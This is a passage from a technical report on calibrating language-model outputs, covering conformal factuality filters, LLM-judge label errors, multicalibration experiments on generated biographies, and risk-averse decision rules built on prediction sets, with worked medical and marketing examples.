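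People labelled the calibration set of GPT-4 claims, and gpt-5-nano labelled the other set, so different labelling standards, as well as different models, may account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who replaces the model behind a filtered system should collect new calibration data before relying on the old threshold.

A second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test outputs with distractors, which were plausible falsehoods that gpt-5-nano wrote and then classified as something it might have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the proportion rose, and on MATH it fell quickly even at 10%. The size of the drop is not very surprising, because if each output has ten true claims, replacing 10% of them puts a falsehood in every output, and a threshold calibrated on clean data cannot account for that.

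Adding distractors to the calibration data helps only if there are enough of them. When a quarter of the test claims were distractors, calibrating with 10% left factuality well below target. Calibrating with 25% restored it but emptied many more outputs. The scores did not separate the distractors from true claims, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both. In practice, nobody knows in advance what proportion to use.

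### Errors in the truth labels

Even with exchangeable data, the method guarantees only that all the remaining claims would be labelled "true". Mohri and Hashimoto note that the guarantee holds for any judge, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact checker, but only relative to that judge. They labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. The 2026 studies mostly use language models to label claims, which makes larger experiments affordable, such as those that need labels for 20 sampled responses to every calibration prompt.

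Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 biography claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73.0%). But if two people disagree about 27% of the claims, it isn't clear what a 95% rate of true outputs would mean. Rubashevskii and colleagues report a better match for GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 0.898 against human labels, though on only 40 claims.

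The direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. If the judge sometimes labels a true claim false but never the reverse, every safe threshold is at least as high as it should be. The guarantee then also holds for whether claims are actually true, though more claims are deleted than necessary. Most of GPT-4o's disagreements with people were in this direction. A judge that rejects whatever its reference text doesn't mention, as gpt-5-nano was instructed to do, also errs in this direction.

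False claims that the judge accepts are more dangerous, and their effect compounds because every claim in an output has to be true. Suppose each filtered text has ten claims, the judge accepts all ten in 90% of texts, and each accepted claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. Then all ten are accepted and true in $0.9 \times 0.99^{10}$, or 81%, of texts. If the chance is 3%, the figure falls to 66%.

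Random labelling errors usually make conformal methods too cautious. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that prediction sets calibrated on noisy labels typically cover the clean labels more often than the target rate, with a few adversarial exceptions. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a related method that accepts a language model's preference between two answers only when it seems reliable. After random flips of up to 20% of the calibration labels, the error rate among accepted preferences stayed below the 10% limit, but at 20% many configurations accepted almost no preferences. Conformal factuality is likely to be similarly sensitive, because a single wrong label can greatly change a text's safe threshold. If the judge marked "He was the 16th US president" as false, the safe threshold in the Lincoln example would rise from 0.70 to 0.98, and every claim would be removed.

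An automatic judge's errors are unlikely to be random, though. If the judge and the scoring model learned the same false claim, that claim gets both a high score and the label "true". The threshold ends up too low, and a test that uses the same judge will still show that the system meets its target. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives the gap between real and nominal coverage for classifiers with corrupted labels, but correcting for that gap requires assumptions about how the labels were corrupted. A more direct safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the filtered outputs against independent sources. The sample needs enough examples from each domain that matters, since a judge that is reliable on film biographies may not be on medical advice in Spanish.

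## The biography experiment: both approaches tested on the same language model outputs

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) directly compares multicalibration with group-conditional conformal prediction, using the same generated biographies, confidence scores and overlapping groups for both. It uses multicalibration to attach a confidence to each claim in a biography, and conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims so that the rest are probably all true.

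### The people, the groups and the scores

Liu and Wu took the names of 8,541 people from a collection of real Google search questions and asked two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, to write a biography of each person. Llama's biographies contained 206,620 claims, about 24 per biography, and Mistral's contained 297,714, about 35 per biography.

The 77 groups come from five attributes in Wikidata, a public database: the number of properties it records for the person (in four bands), region of nationality, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sport, and whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb. The number of properties indicates how much information about the person is available online. Each value of an attribute is a group, and so is each pair of values from two attributes, such as women with fewer than 25 recorded properties.

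The experiment uses three scores as the initial confidence in a claim. The first, self-consistency, is the share of four further biographies that support the claim. The second is the true-or-false score that Detommaso and colleagues used. The third is the model's average rating of its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, with each rating weighted by the probability the model gives it.

Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates and miscalibration are a poor guide to those of models in use today. The comparison between methods is more likely to apply to current models, because every method received the same scores and truth labels. One weakness of the labels is that Llama 2 7B also split the biographies into claims and helped check them against Wikipedia. If it rejects true claims more often when the person's article is short, some of the differences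 between groups come from labeling errors.

### Eight methods

Each approach has a patching version and a regression version, and Liu and Wu ran each of these with and without groups.

| | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, patching | Histogram binning | Patches for each group and stated value |
| Confidence, regression | Platt scaling | Platt scaling plus one number per group |
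| Claim deletion, patching | One split conformal threshold | Thresholds patched group by group |
| Claim deletion, regression | Quantile regression on the claim scores | The same plus one number per group |

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores. Adding one number per group turns it into the logistic multiaccuracy method described earlier, although Liu and Wu classify it as a multicalibration method.

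For claim deletion, the quantile regression predicts a biography's safe threshold from its claim scores, which the method first resizes to a list of 25. The version with groups works like BatchGCP. To save computation, Liu and Wu gave it only the groups defined by single attributes, although the evaluation also included groups defined by pairs of attributes.

The patching version for claim deletion is simpler than BatchMVP. It starts from one threshold, finds the group with the largest coverage gap (squared and weighted by the group's size), and gives all its members that group's own conformal threshold. It repeats this until the largest gap stops shrinking. In the four-cell example with only M and S on the list, it would raise the threshold from 0.577 to 0.8 in M and then in S, which gives the same thresholds as the largest-threshold method. A later patch overwrites earlier ones wherever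 groups overlap, so correcting one group's coverage can worsen another's.

Liu and Wu call this goal "multivalid", but they define it as coverage within each group, which is group-conditional coverage in this report's terms. They did not measure coverage at each threshold value.

### Calibration of single claims

The main measure is again the average squared calibration error, computed over all claims and within each group. The table shows results for Llama's self-consistency scores, averaged over ten random splits, each using 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing. The last column is the square root of the worst group's error, in percentage points.

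| Correction | All claims | Average over groups | Worst group | Typical gap in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 0.334 | 0.423 | 65 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0088 | 0.0160 | 0.0771 | 28 |
| Patching with groups | 0.00038 | 0.0029 | 0.0148 | 12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.00022 | 0.0064 | 0.0579 | 24 |
| Platt scaling with groups | 0.00015 | 0.0011 | 0.0063 | 8 |

Platt scaling's typical error over all claims, shown in the first column, is 1.5 percentage points, but its error is 24 points in the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with few recorded properties. Adding the group numbers reduces that error to 8 points.

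The five groups that improved most were the same for both models and both kinds of method, and all consisted of people with few recorded properties. Some groups did slightly worse with the regression version, but their errors were already tiny. For Llama, the average error in the five groups that got worse by the most rose from 0.0016 to 0.0024.

Across the six combinations of model and score, the worst group's error was between 0.057 and 0.071 with Platt scaling alone and between 0.005 and 0.007 when Platt scaling also used group information. Group information also improved calibration over all claims, except for Llama's own ratings, which Platt scaling alone had already corrected almost perfectly.

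As with exam questions, most of the reduction in squared error comes from a single correction applied to all scores. For Llama's self-consistency scores, Platt scaling reduced squared error from 0.475 to 0.152, and adding groups reduced it further to 0.143. The groups matter mainly for the people on whom the model is least accurate. In the group with the highest squared error, adding them reduced it from 0.285 to 0.235.

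### Coverage of whole biographies

For claim deletion, the measure is coverage error, the absolute difference between the target and the share of filtered biographies with no false claims. Over all biographies, the two methods that don't use group information came very close to every target from 50% to 90%, but their average error within groups reached 10 percentage points in some settings. Adding group information reduced the average group error for both models, all three scores and both kinds of method.

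The table gives coverage errors in percentage points for a 90% target with self-consistency scores. It shows the averages for the five groups that gained most from group information and the five that gained least.

| Model and method | Most helped: without groups | With groups | Least helped: without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, patching | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama, regression | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
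| Mistral, patching | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, regression | 7.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The improvement came with little loss of text. With and without groups, the methods kept about the same number of claims per biography and removed every claim from about the same share of biographies.

### Why the comparison is uneven

Group information sometimes reduced calibration error by a factor of ten, but it never reduced coverage error that much. Liu and Wu suggest that the conformal methods had too little calibration data or that their task is harder. Part of the difference arises because calibration error is squared and coverage error is not. When squared error falls from 0.058 to 0.0063, its square root falls from 24 points to 8, a factor of three. The regression version of claim deletion reduced coverage error by the same factor in the groups it helped most, from 5.8 points to 1.9 for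 Llama.

Calibrated confidence also has far more calibration data, because it uses each claim as an example. Llama's biographies provide about 165,000 claims, but only about 6,800 examples for conformal factuality, which uses whole biographies. Claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so the real difference is smaller than this ratio suggests. A group with 5% of the people has about 85 biographies in each test split, so even a threshold with exactly 90% coverage would appear to miss the target by 2.6 points on average, by chance. The remaining errors in the table are between 1.7 and 3.0 points, so there may be little real error left to remove.

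A smaller run with 683 people supports the same conclusion. Only 546 biographies were available for calibration, and group information no longer improved coverage within groups. It still improved the calibration of confidence scores, for which this run had more than 17,000 claims for Llama. The worst group's calibration error fell from 0.050 with Platt scaling to 0.035 with group information. Someone with a few hundred labelled texts can therefore expect correcting confidence scores by group to help more than correcting deletion thresholds by group.

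### A promise that varies with the prompt

Liu and Wu fixed the guaranteed level and let the amount of deleted text vary. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) lets both vary. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, the standard filter removed almost all of its answer at a 90% level. The paper's method kept nearly all of the answer, with a guaranteed level of 63%.

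A varying promise is useful only if it is calibrated. Write $c(X)$ for the probability stated with the answer to prompt $X$. For every group $G$ and every interval $I$ of stated probabilities, such as 70% to 80%, the goal is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all kept claims are true} \mid c(X) \in I,\, X \in G) = \mathbb{E}[c(X) \mid c(X) \in I,\, X \in G].$$

This guarantee is close to multicalibration, but it applies to a whole filtered text instead of a single claim. Cherian and colleagues note that it also averages over possible calibration samples, whereas multicalibration holds for the specific calibration data used.

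The method first uses separate data to find, for each answer, the error rate at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims. It learns to predict a sufficient rate from features of the prompt and the answer. It then runs conditional calibration on the safe thresholds, using each example's own error rate in the pinball loss. To guarantee the equation above, the class of threshold functions must include an indicator for every combination of interval and group. If the class contains only constants, the stated coverage levels are right on average but can be meaningless individually. In one simulation, actual coverage was unrelated to the stated level.

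The main test used medical questions from several public datasets. The function class contained indicators for the source dataset and for 5-point intervals of the promised level, but not for their combinations. The theorem therefore covers each dataset and each interval separately, and a promised level of 70% could still be too high within one dataset and too low within another. With 2,354 calibration questions, the promised levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported them. A language model had also written many of the reference answers.

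Cherian and colleagues also train the claim score, weighting four existing scores so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. Changing a weight changes both the claim scores and the conformal threshold, so the training has to account for both. This is feasible because the fitted threshold function passes exactly through a few calibration scores, and small changes in the weights move it predictably. At a fixed 90% level, filtering with the trained score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the self-consistency score alone.

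The scores were less informative on the 8,516 biographies. A guarantee of no false claims could rarely have been made with a probability above 50%, so the experiment allowed up to three false claims per biography. A single threshold gave uneven coverage across five bands of monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from under 100 to over a million. Conditional calibration gave accurate coverage in every band, keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. Its function class was a smooth curve in page views and did not include the bands themselves, so its accuracy in each band is an empirical result.

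### Several scoring models and disjoint groups

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* argues that a guarantee whose level varies is unsuitable for medicine or law, where users need a fixed one. Its method, MACI, keeps the level fixed and is designed to delete fewer claims. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average of the estimates. It then adds claims, from most to least probable, as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. With the Lincoln scores from the previous section, the products are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.62 after one, two and three claims, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two.

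If the probabilities were correct and the claims independent, this product would be the chance that every kept claim is true. It accounts for the length of the text, as does the product score that Emmenegger and colleagues use for whole responses, but a cut-off on single claims does not. Because real scores are imperfect, MACI calibrates the threshold on the product separately in each of several disjoint groups, which gives it the Mondrian guarantee within each group.

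The groups were three types of medical question, three bands of page views for biographies, three subject areas for questions written by experts, and three levels of risk based on features of the text. Each dataset had 1,500 examples for fitting and calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows the average share of claims kept.

| Data and target | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | MACI |
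|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |

Overall coverage was within about a percentage point of the target for all three methods. At the 90% target, coverage across the three types of medical question ranged from 86% to 93% for Cherian and colleagues' method and was 90% in each for MACI. The setup favoured MACI, because its groups were the ones used in the evaluation, while Cherian and colleagues' method had to approximate them from general features.

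Most of MACI's advantage on medical questions seems to come from the product rule. With the same self-consistency scores as the other methods, MACI kept 36% to 49% of claims in the three risk groups at the 90% target, compared with 22% to 41% for Cherian and colleagues' method. Using the three scoring models raised MACI's range only to 41% to 52%.

The paper also tested a version of BatchMVP, which kept only 1% to 3% of biography claims at 90% coverage. The low retention probably comes from judging a text by its single worst claim. The paper attributes it to the extra requirement of coverage at each threshold value, but the ordinary filter has no such requirement and kept only 1% on the same dataset.

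With 24 groups instead of three, MACI's coverage was near the target on average but varied widely between runs. Pooling similar groups made coverage steadier but removed the exact guarantee. Coverage suffered more when MACI was calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones, falling to between 65% and 77% in the three risk groups, against a target of 80%. Resampling the calibration data to resemble the new questions raised the two lower figures to 76% and 84%, but the third ended at 75%.

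### Sets with at least one correct answer

Deleting claims helps little when the answer is a single number or name. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a method that samples several answers and returns those that a separate verifier scores well enough. The method guarantees that the returned set contains at least one correct answer with a specified probability. The nonconformity score of a calibration question is the best verifier score among its correct answers, and conditional calibration fits a threshold that depends on features of the question. No threshold can help when every sampled answer is wrong, so the sampling limits the coverage a user gets.

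The questions were grouped by difficulty. For TriviaQA, the hard group was the 7.5% of questions with the most varied answers or the worst verifier scores. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was split into five equal groups by average verifier score. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and each GSM8K problem had five sampled answers.

| Data, target and method | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers per set |
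|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 75%: one threshold | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
| TriviaQA, 75%: conditional, full sets | 74.8% | 74.1% | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA, 75%: conditional, shortened sets | 72.7% | 65.2% | 1.03 |
| GSM8K, 95%: one threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| GSM8K, 95%: conditional, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| GSM8K, 95%: best-scored answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

On TriviaQA, the full sets bring coverage on the hard questions almost up to the target with a small increase in set size. The shortened sets drop any accepted answer sampled after the best-scored one. Ye and colleagues present the shortened sets as the most efficient version, but the guarantee applies to the full sets. On TriviaQA, the shortened sets' coverage is below the target both overall and in the hard group. An ordinary learned threshold, fitted without the new case, does about as well as the full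 sets, with 74.0% coverage in the hard group and 1.22 answers per set.

The mathematics results are less favourable to prediction sets. Returning only the best-scored answer gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The conditional sets raised coverage in the worst group by two percentage points, but it was still well below 95%, and the sets contained more than twice as many answers.

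Ye and colleagues also prove a coverage bound for the particular calibration sample used, which conditional calibration lacked. They add a penalty to the fit and raise the coverage target by a small margin that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound applies to coverage over all questions, not within groups. In their simulations, they set the permitted chance of failure to 90%, so the bound needed to hold for only one calibration sample in ten.

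## Risk-averse calibration: which decision makers need sets and which need probabilities

A doctor choosing a treatment could work from a calibrated probability for each diagnosis or from a set of plausible diagnoses. Probabilities suit a decision maker who wants the best result on average, while sets suit one who would give up some average benefit for a high probability of a good result. Both decision makers need a utility $u(a,y)$, which measures how good action $a$ is when the true outcome is $y$.

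### Acting on calibrated forecasts

A forecast here is a list $p$ with a probability $p_y$ for each possible outcome $y$. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the list $p$, each outcome $y$ occurs with frequency $p_y$. The best response to $p$ is the action that would maximise expected utility if $p$ were true:

$$a^*(p) = \arg\max_a \sum_y p_y\,u(a,y).$$

A classical result states that when forecasts are calibrated, no other rule that uses only the forecast has higher expected utility. To prove it, take any such rule $\pi$ and look at the inputs that receive the forecast $p$. The rule takes the same action $\pi(p)$ on all of them, and their outcomes have frequencies $p$, so its average utility there is

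$$\sum_y p_y\,u(\pi(p),y) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_y p_y\,u(a,y).$$

The right side is the average utility of the best response on the same inputs. Since this holds for every $p$, it also holds on average over all inputs.

Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the same proof to show that an agent can predict its own performance, because the expected utility it computes from the forecast equals the average utility it will get. But the theorem guarantees only the best use of a forecast, however uninformative. For example, if the forecast is always the base rates, the best response is the same action for everyone.

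Decision calibration is a weaker condition that requires forecasts to be right only on average over the inputs that lead to the same action. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that this is enough to make the best response minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule guarantees a higher utility across all the true frequencies that the calibration conditions allow. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so if the forecasts are right on average over the inputs where the agent takes action $a$, the agent gets the average utility that the forecasts implied. No rule can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be exactly right.

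### Value at risk and the max-min rule

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, look for a similar result for risk-averse agents. With a permitted error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the value at risk of an action is the highest utility that it reaches with probability at least 90%. Ideally the agent would choose the action with the highest value at risk for each input. That requires the true probabilities at that input, which data cannot supply without further assumptions, so Kiyani and colleagues average over inputs instead. Their agent chooses an action $a(x)$ and a promised utility $\nu(x)$ for each input $x$. It maximises the average promise $\mathbb{E}[\nu(X)]$, subject to

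$$\mathbb{P}\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose the agent knows nothing about the outcome except a prediction set $C(x)$ with marginal coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. The max-min rule chooses the action with the best worst case over the set,

$$a(x) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y),$$

and promises the utility of that worst case. Whenever the set contains the true outcome, the agent gets at least what the rule promised, so the promise holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

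No rule that uses only the prediction set can guarantee more utility than the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case over the set. Whatever action a rule picks for $C(x)$, the population might consist entirely of copies of $x$ whose true outcome is the worst member of the set for that action. Coverage in this population is 100%, so the coverage guarantee allows it, and the rule gets only its worst-case utility. This argument concerns the least favourable population, so it is little help in comparing rules on ordinary data.

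### Three diagnoses and two treatments

A patient might have diagnosis A, B or C, with probabilities of 70%, 22% and 8%. A targeted drug works very well for A and well for C, but does nothing for B. A broad drug works moderately well for all three.

| | A (70%) | B (22%) | C (8%) | Expected utility | Value at risk (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted drug | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7.64 | 0 |
| Broad drug | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

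The targeted drug is the best response to these probabilities. The two most likely diagnoses have a total probability of 92%, so the prediction set is {A, B}. Over this set, the worst-case utility is 0 for the targeted drug and 6 for the broad drug, so a decision maker using the max-min rule chooses the broad drug.

Neither choice is a mistake, because the targeted drug does better on average but leaves 22% of such patients with no benefit. If C stays at 8%, the broad drug is the better choice under value at risk once the probability of B exceeds 10%, but under expected utility only once that probability exceeds about 38%.

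### Why the best sets depend on the utilities

Reducing a full distribution to a set might seem certain to lose something that matters for the decision. Kiyani and colleagues prove that it costs a value-at-risk agent nothing, provided that the set is well designed. Start with the best possible actions $a(x)$ and promises $\nu(x)$, chosen with full knowledge of the population, and define

$$C(x) = \{\,y : u(a(x),y) \ge \nu(x)\,\}.$$

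This set contains the true outcome exactly when the promise holds, so its coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. The worst case of $a(x)$ over the set is at least $\nu(x)$, so the max-min rule promises at least as much as the original policy did. (If a set is empty, adding the outcome with the highest attainable utility repairs the argument.)

Such a set lists the outcomes that the chosen action handles well, which need not be the most likely ones. Suppose a second patient has probabilities of 84%, 9% and 7% for diagnoses A, B and C. The two most likely diagnoses again form the set {A, B}, for which the max-min rule selects the broad drug, with a worst case of 6. But {A, C} also covers more than 90%, and over that set the targeted drug has a worst case of 8. {A, C} is therefore the better set for this decision, even though B is more likely than C. A reader who took it for a list of the most likely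 diagnoses would be misled, and a hospital with other drugs would need other sets.

The best sets also distribute coverage unevenly across inputs. Let $\theta(x,t)$ be the highest utility that the agent can promise for input $x$ with probability $t$. Raising $t$ lowers the promise, a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others. The optimal solution puts a single price $\beta$ on coverage and chooses, for each input, the $t$ that maximises

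$$\theta(x,t) + \beta t.$$

It sets the price so that coverage averages $1-\alpha$ over all inputs.

Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the practical algorithm, uses the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. For each candidate outcome, it adds the new case with that outcome to the calibration data, finds the smallest weight on coverage that gives enough coverage, and keeps the candidate if the resulting set contains it. If the cases are exchangeable, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any model. A poor model lowers the guaranteed utility, but the guarantee still holds at the required rate.

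### Chest X-rays and film recommendations

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays labeled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Taking no action had a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while additional testing had a utility of 4 for the healthy patient and 8 for the one with COVID-19. The main comparison method applied a strong form of decision calibration to the model's probabilities and then chose the action with the highest expected utility.

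The best response had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With $\alpha$ at 2%, RAC reduced that share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. RAC also had higher promises and average utility than the max-min rule with split conformal sets. This held for two standard nonconformity scores and for a third tailored to the max-min rule.

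The second test used film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was the user's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Under the max-min rule, recommending a film is therefore better than not recommending it only if the film's set contains no rating below 4. With $\alpha$ at 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

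The 60% figure depends on the classifier and the utility table as well as the decision rule. With these utilities, taking no action beats testing only if "normal" is at least a third more probable than COVID-19, so the model must have assigned "normal" a higher probability than COVID-19 for most COVID-19 patients. A hospital that regards an untreated case as a critical mistake could assign it a utility far below 0, which would also change the best response. Risk aversion is easier to justify when the utilities leave out some of the harm, or when someone has to guarantee a minimum standard of care.

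### What a risk-neutral user can do with a set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely. A calibrated probability determines what a user who maximises expected utility should do, but a set leaves several responses open. In their example, three states have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains the second and third. A user who keeps the prior odds within the set assigns those two states about 63% and 32%, leaving 5% for the first. A user who ignores the first state and treats the other two as equally likely assigns 50% to each. Someone who has seen many past sets and their outcomes could instead use how often each state occurred when this set was given.

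These readings can lead to different treatments. For the patient with the set {A, B}, dividing belief evenly gives the targeted drug an expected utility of 5, so the user chooses the broad drug. Keeping the odds of A to B at 70 to 22, with 10% for C, gives the targeted drug 7.65, and the user chooses that instead. (The next section covers experiments on what people actually do with sets.)

The max-min theorem resolves the ambiguity only for value-at-risk agents. Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be a reasonable assumption in settings such as medical diagnosis, but note that it will not fit every use.

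They also note that calibrated probabilities reflect only the information available to the model. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something that should change the probability, and could make a worse decision by following the model. Their ideal is a predictor that stays calibrated given both the doctor's prediction and the model's. This amounts to multicalibration with some groups defined by the doctor's judgement. Prediction sets have the same weakness, because their coverage can be far below 90% among patients about whom the doctor has a specific concern.

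### Losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, give one answer to the question of what a risk-neutral user should do: minimise the expected loss in the worst case that coverage allows. For an action $a$, let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the largest loss over outcomes in the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the largest loss over outcomes outside it. An opponent who must leave at least $1-\alpha$ of the probability inside the set can cause an expected loss of at most

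$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\max\big(\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a),\, 0\big),$$

by putting $1-\alpha$ on the worst outcome inside and $\alpha$ on the worst one outside, if that is worse still. The user picks the action that makes this bound smallest.

The second term matters when an outcome outside the set would be disastrous. Suppose the broad drug is dangerous for patients with C, so its utility for them is −90 instead of 6. For the first patient, the max-min rule over {A, B} still chooses the broad drug, because C is not in the set. The drug's value at risk is also still 6, which it reaches with 92% probability, but its expected utility is now −1.68. If loss is 10 minus utility, Wang and Dobriban's bound is 10 for the targeted drug and $4 + 0.1 \times 96 = 13.6$ for the broad one, so their rule chooses the targeted drug. With the original utilities, the broad drug's bound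 is 4, and both their rule and max-min choose it.

Value at risk limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are, as Simeone points out. Conditional value at risk measures severity by averaging utility over the worst 10% of outcomes. When the broad drug is the dangerous version, this average is 0 for the targeted drug and −70.8 for the broad one.

Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for the ideal case of coverage at every input. In practice they apply it to sets with marginal coverage, and they also design sets to suit the rule. They repeated the X-ray experiment on 20 random data splits. With the original utilities, their method made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. They then increased tenfold the losses for leaving an ill patient untreated or giving the wrong treatment. With these larger losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as $\alpha$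 grew, while their method stayed stable and made almost no critical mistakes. In a simplified driving task built from road images, RAC's average loss began to rise once $\alpha$ passed about 3%.

The best response to calibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss with the original utilities. With the larger penalties, the new method came close but did not clearly beat it. For someone who wants to minimise expected loss, a set is therefore mainly a substitute when good probabilities are not available.

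### When the choice changes the outcome

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the theory from outcomes that the action doesn't affect, such as a patient's diagnosis, to outcomes that it does, such as the patient's recovery after taking a prescribed drug. Each action needs its own prediction set for the outcome that would follow it, and the max-min rule compares the actions' worst cases over their respective sets.

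Coverage of 90% for each action separately does not guarantee 90% coverage for the chosen action. Suppose there are two treatments, and each treatment's set looks most favourable exactly when it is wrong, so the max-min rule picks that treatment. If the two sets are wrong for different patients, the set for the chosen treatment misses the outcome 20% of the time. Zheng and Jin therefore require policy-coupled coverage, which means that the set for the action the rule chooses must contain the resulting outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They prove that the max-min rule is again optimal when only this coverage is known, and that a value-at-risk agent again loses nothing by using well-designed sets.

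The sets determine the action, but the action determines which set has to be right. To avoid this circularity, the method first learns a policy and keeps it fixed. It then calibrates on past cases in which the action taken matched the policy, weighting each case by one over the probability of that action so that together they represent the whole population. The coverage proof assumes that these probabilities are known, as they are in a randomised trial.

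Zheng and Jin tested the method on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom received an email at random. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. An email had a utility of 0.90 if a visit followed and 0.10 if not, and sending nothing had a utility of 0.25 or 0.40. RAC, which used the same set for a customer whether or not an email was sent, covered the outcome more often than necessary. The new method's coverage stayed close to the target, and its utility guarantee was higher on average at every error rate from 2% to 20%. At low error rates it gave more definite sets to customers who received no email, and at high error rates it sent more emails. In a simulation with three actions, however, RAC's coverage was slightly below the target.

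### An agent who serves one group

The classical theorem about best responses holds on average over everyone who receives a forecast, so it may not hold for a clinic that sees only some of them. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient receive the forecast of 70%, 22% and 8%. The true probabilities are 95%, 0% and 5% for one kind and 45%, 44% and 11% for the other. The forecast is calibrated, and the best response to it is the targeted drug. But in a clinic that treats only the second kind, the targeted drug has an expected utility of 5.38, compared with 6 for the broad drug.

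Multicalibration prevents this if the clinic's patients are a listed group. The proof above then works within the group, because outcomes still have frequencies $p$ among members who receive the forecast $p$. The best response is therefore optimal for an agent who serves only that group. It is also optimal among rules that use both the forecast and group membership, so an agent who knows that a patient belongs to the group gains nothing by adjusting the forecast.

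For a value-at-risk agent, a marginal guarantee can fail in a worse way. Suppose two thirds of patients certainly have A, and the other third are like the first patient, with probabilities of 70%, 22% and 8%. The best marginal policy gives everyone the targeted drug, with the set {A} and a promise of 10, the highest possible. The promise holds for all the easy patients and 70% of the hard ones, which is exactly 90% overall. In a clinic that sees only the hard patients, it fails 30% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction may undercover a hard group as a side effect, but here the optimisation places the misses in that group because covering those patients would lower the promises most.

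Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to a guarantee within each listed group, including groups that overlap. The argument for the max-min rule still applies, because if sets cover the truth for 90% of a group, promises hold for at least 90% of that group. In the example, at most a third of the hard patients could receive a promise of 10 under a policy with this guarantee. Most hard patients would receive the broad drug and a promise of 6.

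A doctor may also want a guarantee for each action, since a policy can be safe on average but unsafe whenever it recommends surgery. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require 90% coverage among the cases where the agent takes each action. These cases depend on the sets themselves, so they cannot be listed in advance as a group. The method extends conditional calibration with a separate threshold for each action. On two real datasets, it brought the error rate for each action closer to the target than standard conformal methods did, with competitive utility. Sets with this property always yield a policy that is safe for each action, but a policy chosen without using sets may achieve more, so the no-loss theorem does not fully hold here.

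A guarantee for each action does not ensure one for each group. In the example with easy and hard patients, everyone receives the targeted drug and the promise holds for 90% of them, which meets the action guarantee, but it holds for only 70% of the hard patients. Multicalibrated probabilities provide the risk-neutral counterpart of both guarantees. The best response depends only on the forecast, so if forecasts are calibrated at every value within a group, the average utility of each action in that group matches what the forecasts imply.

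## People who are shown prediction sets: what the experiments found

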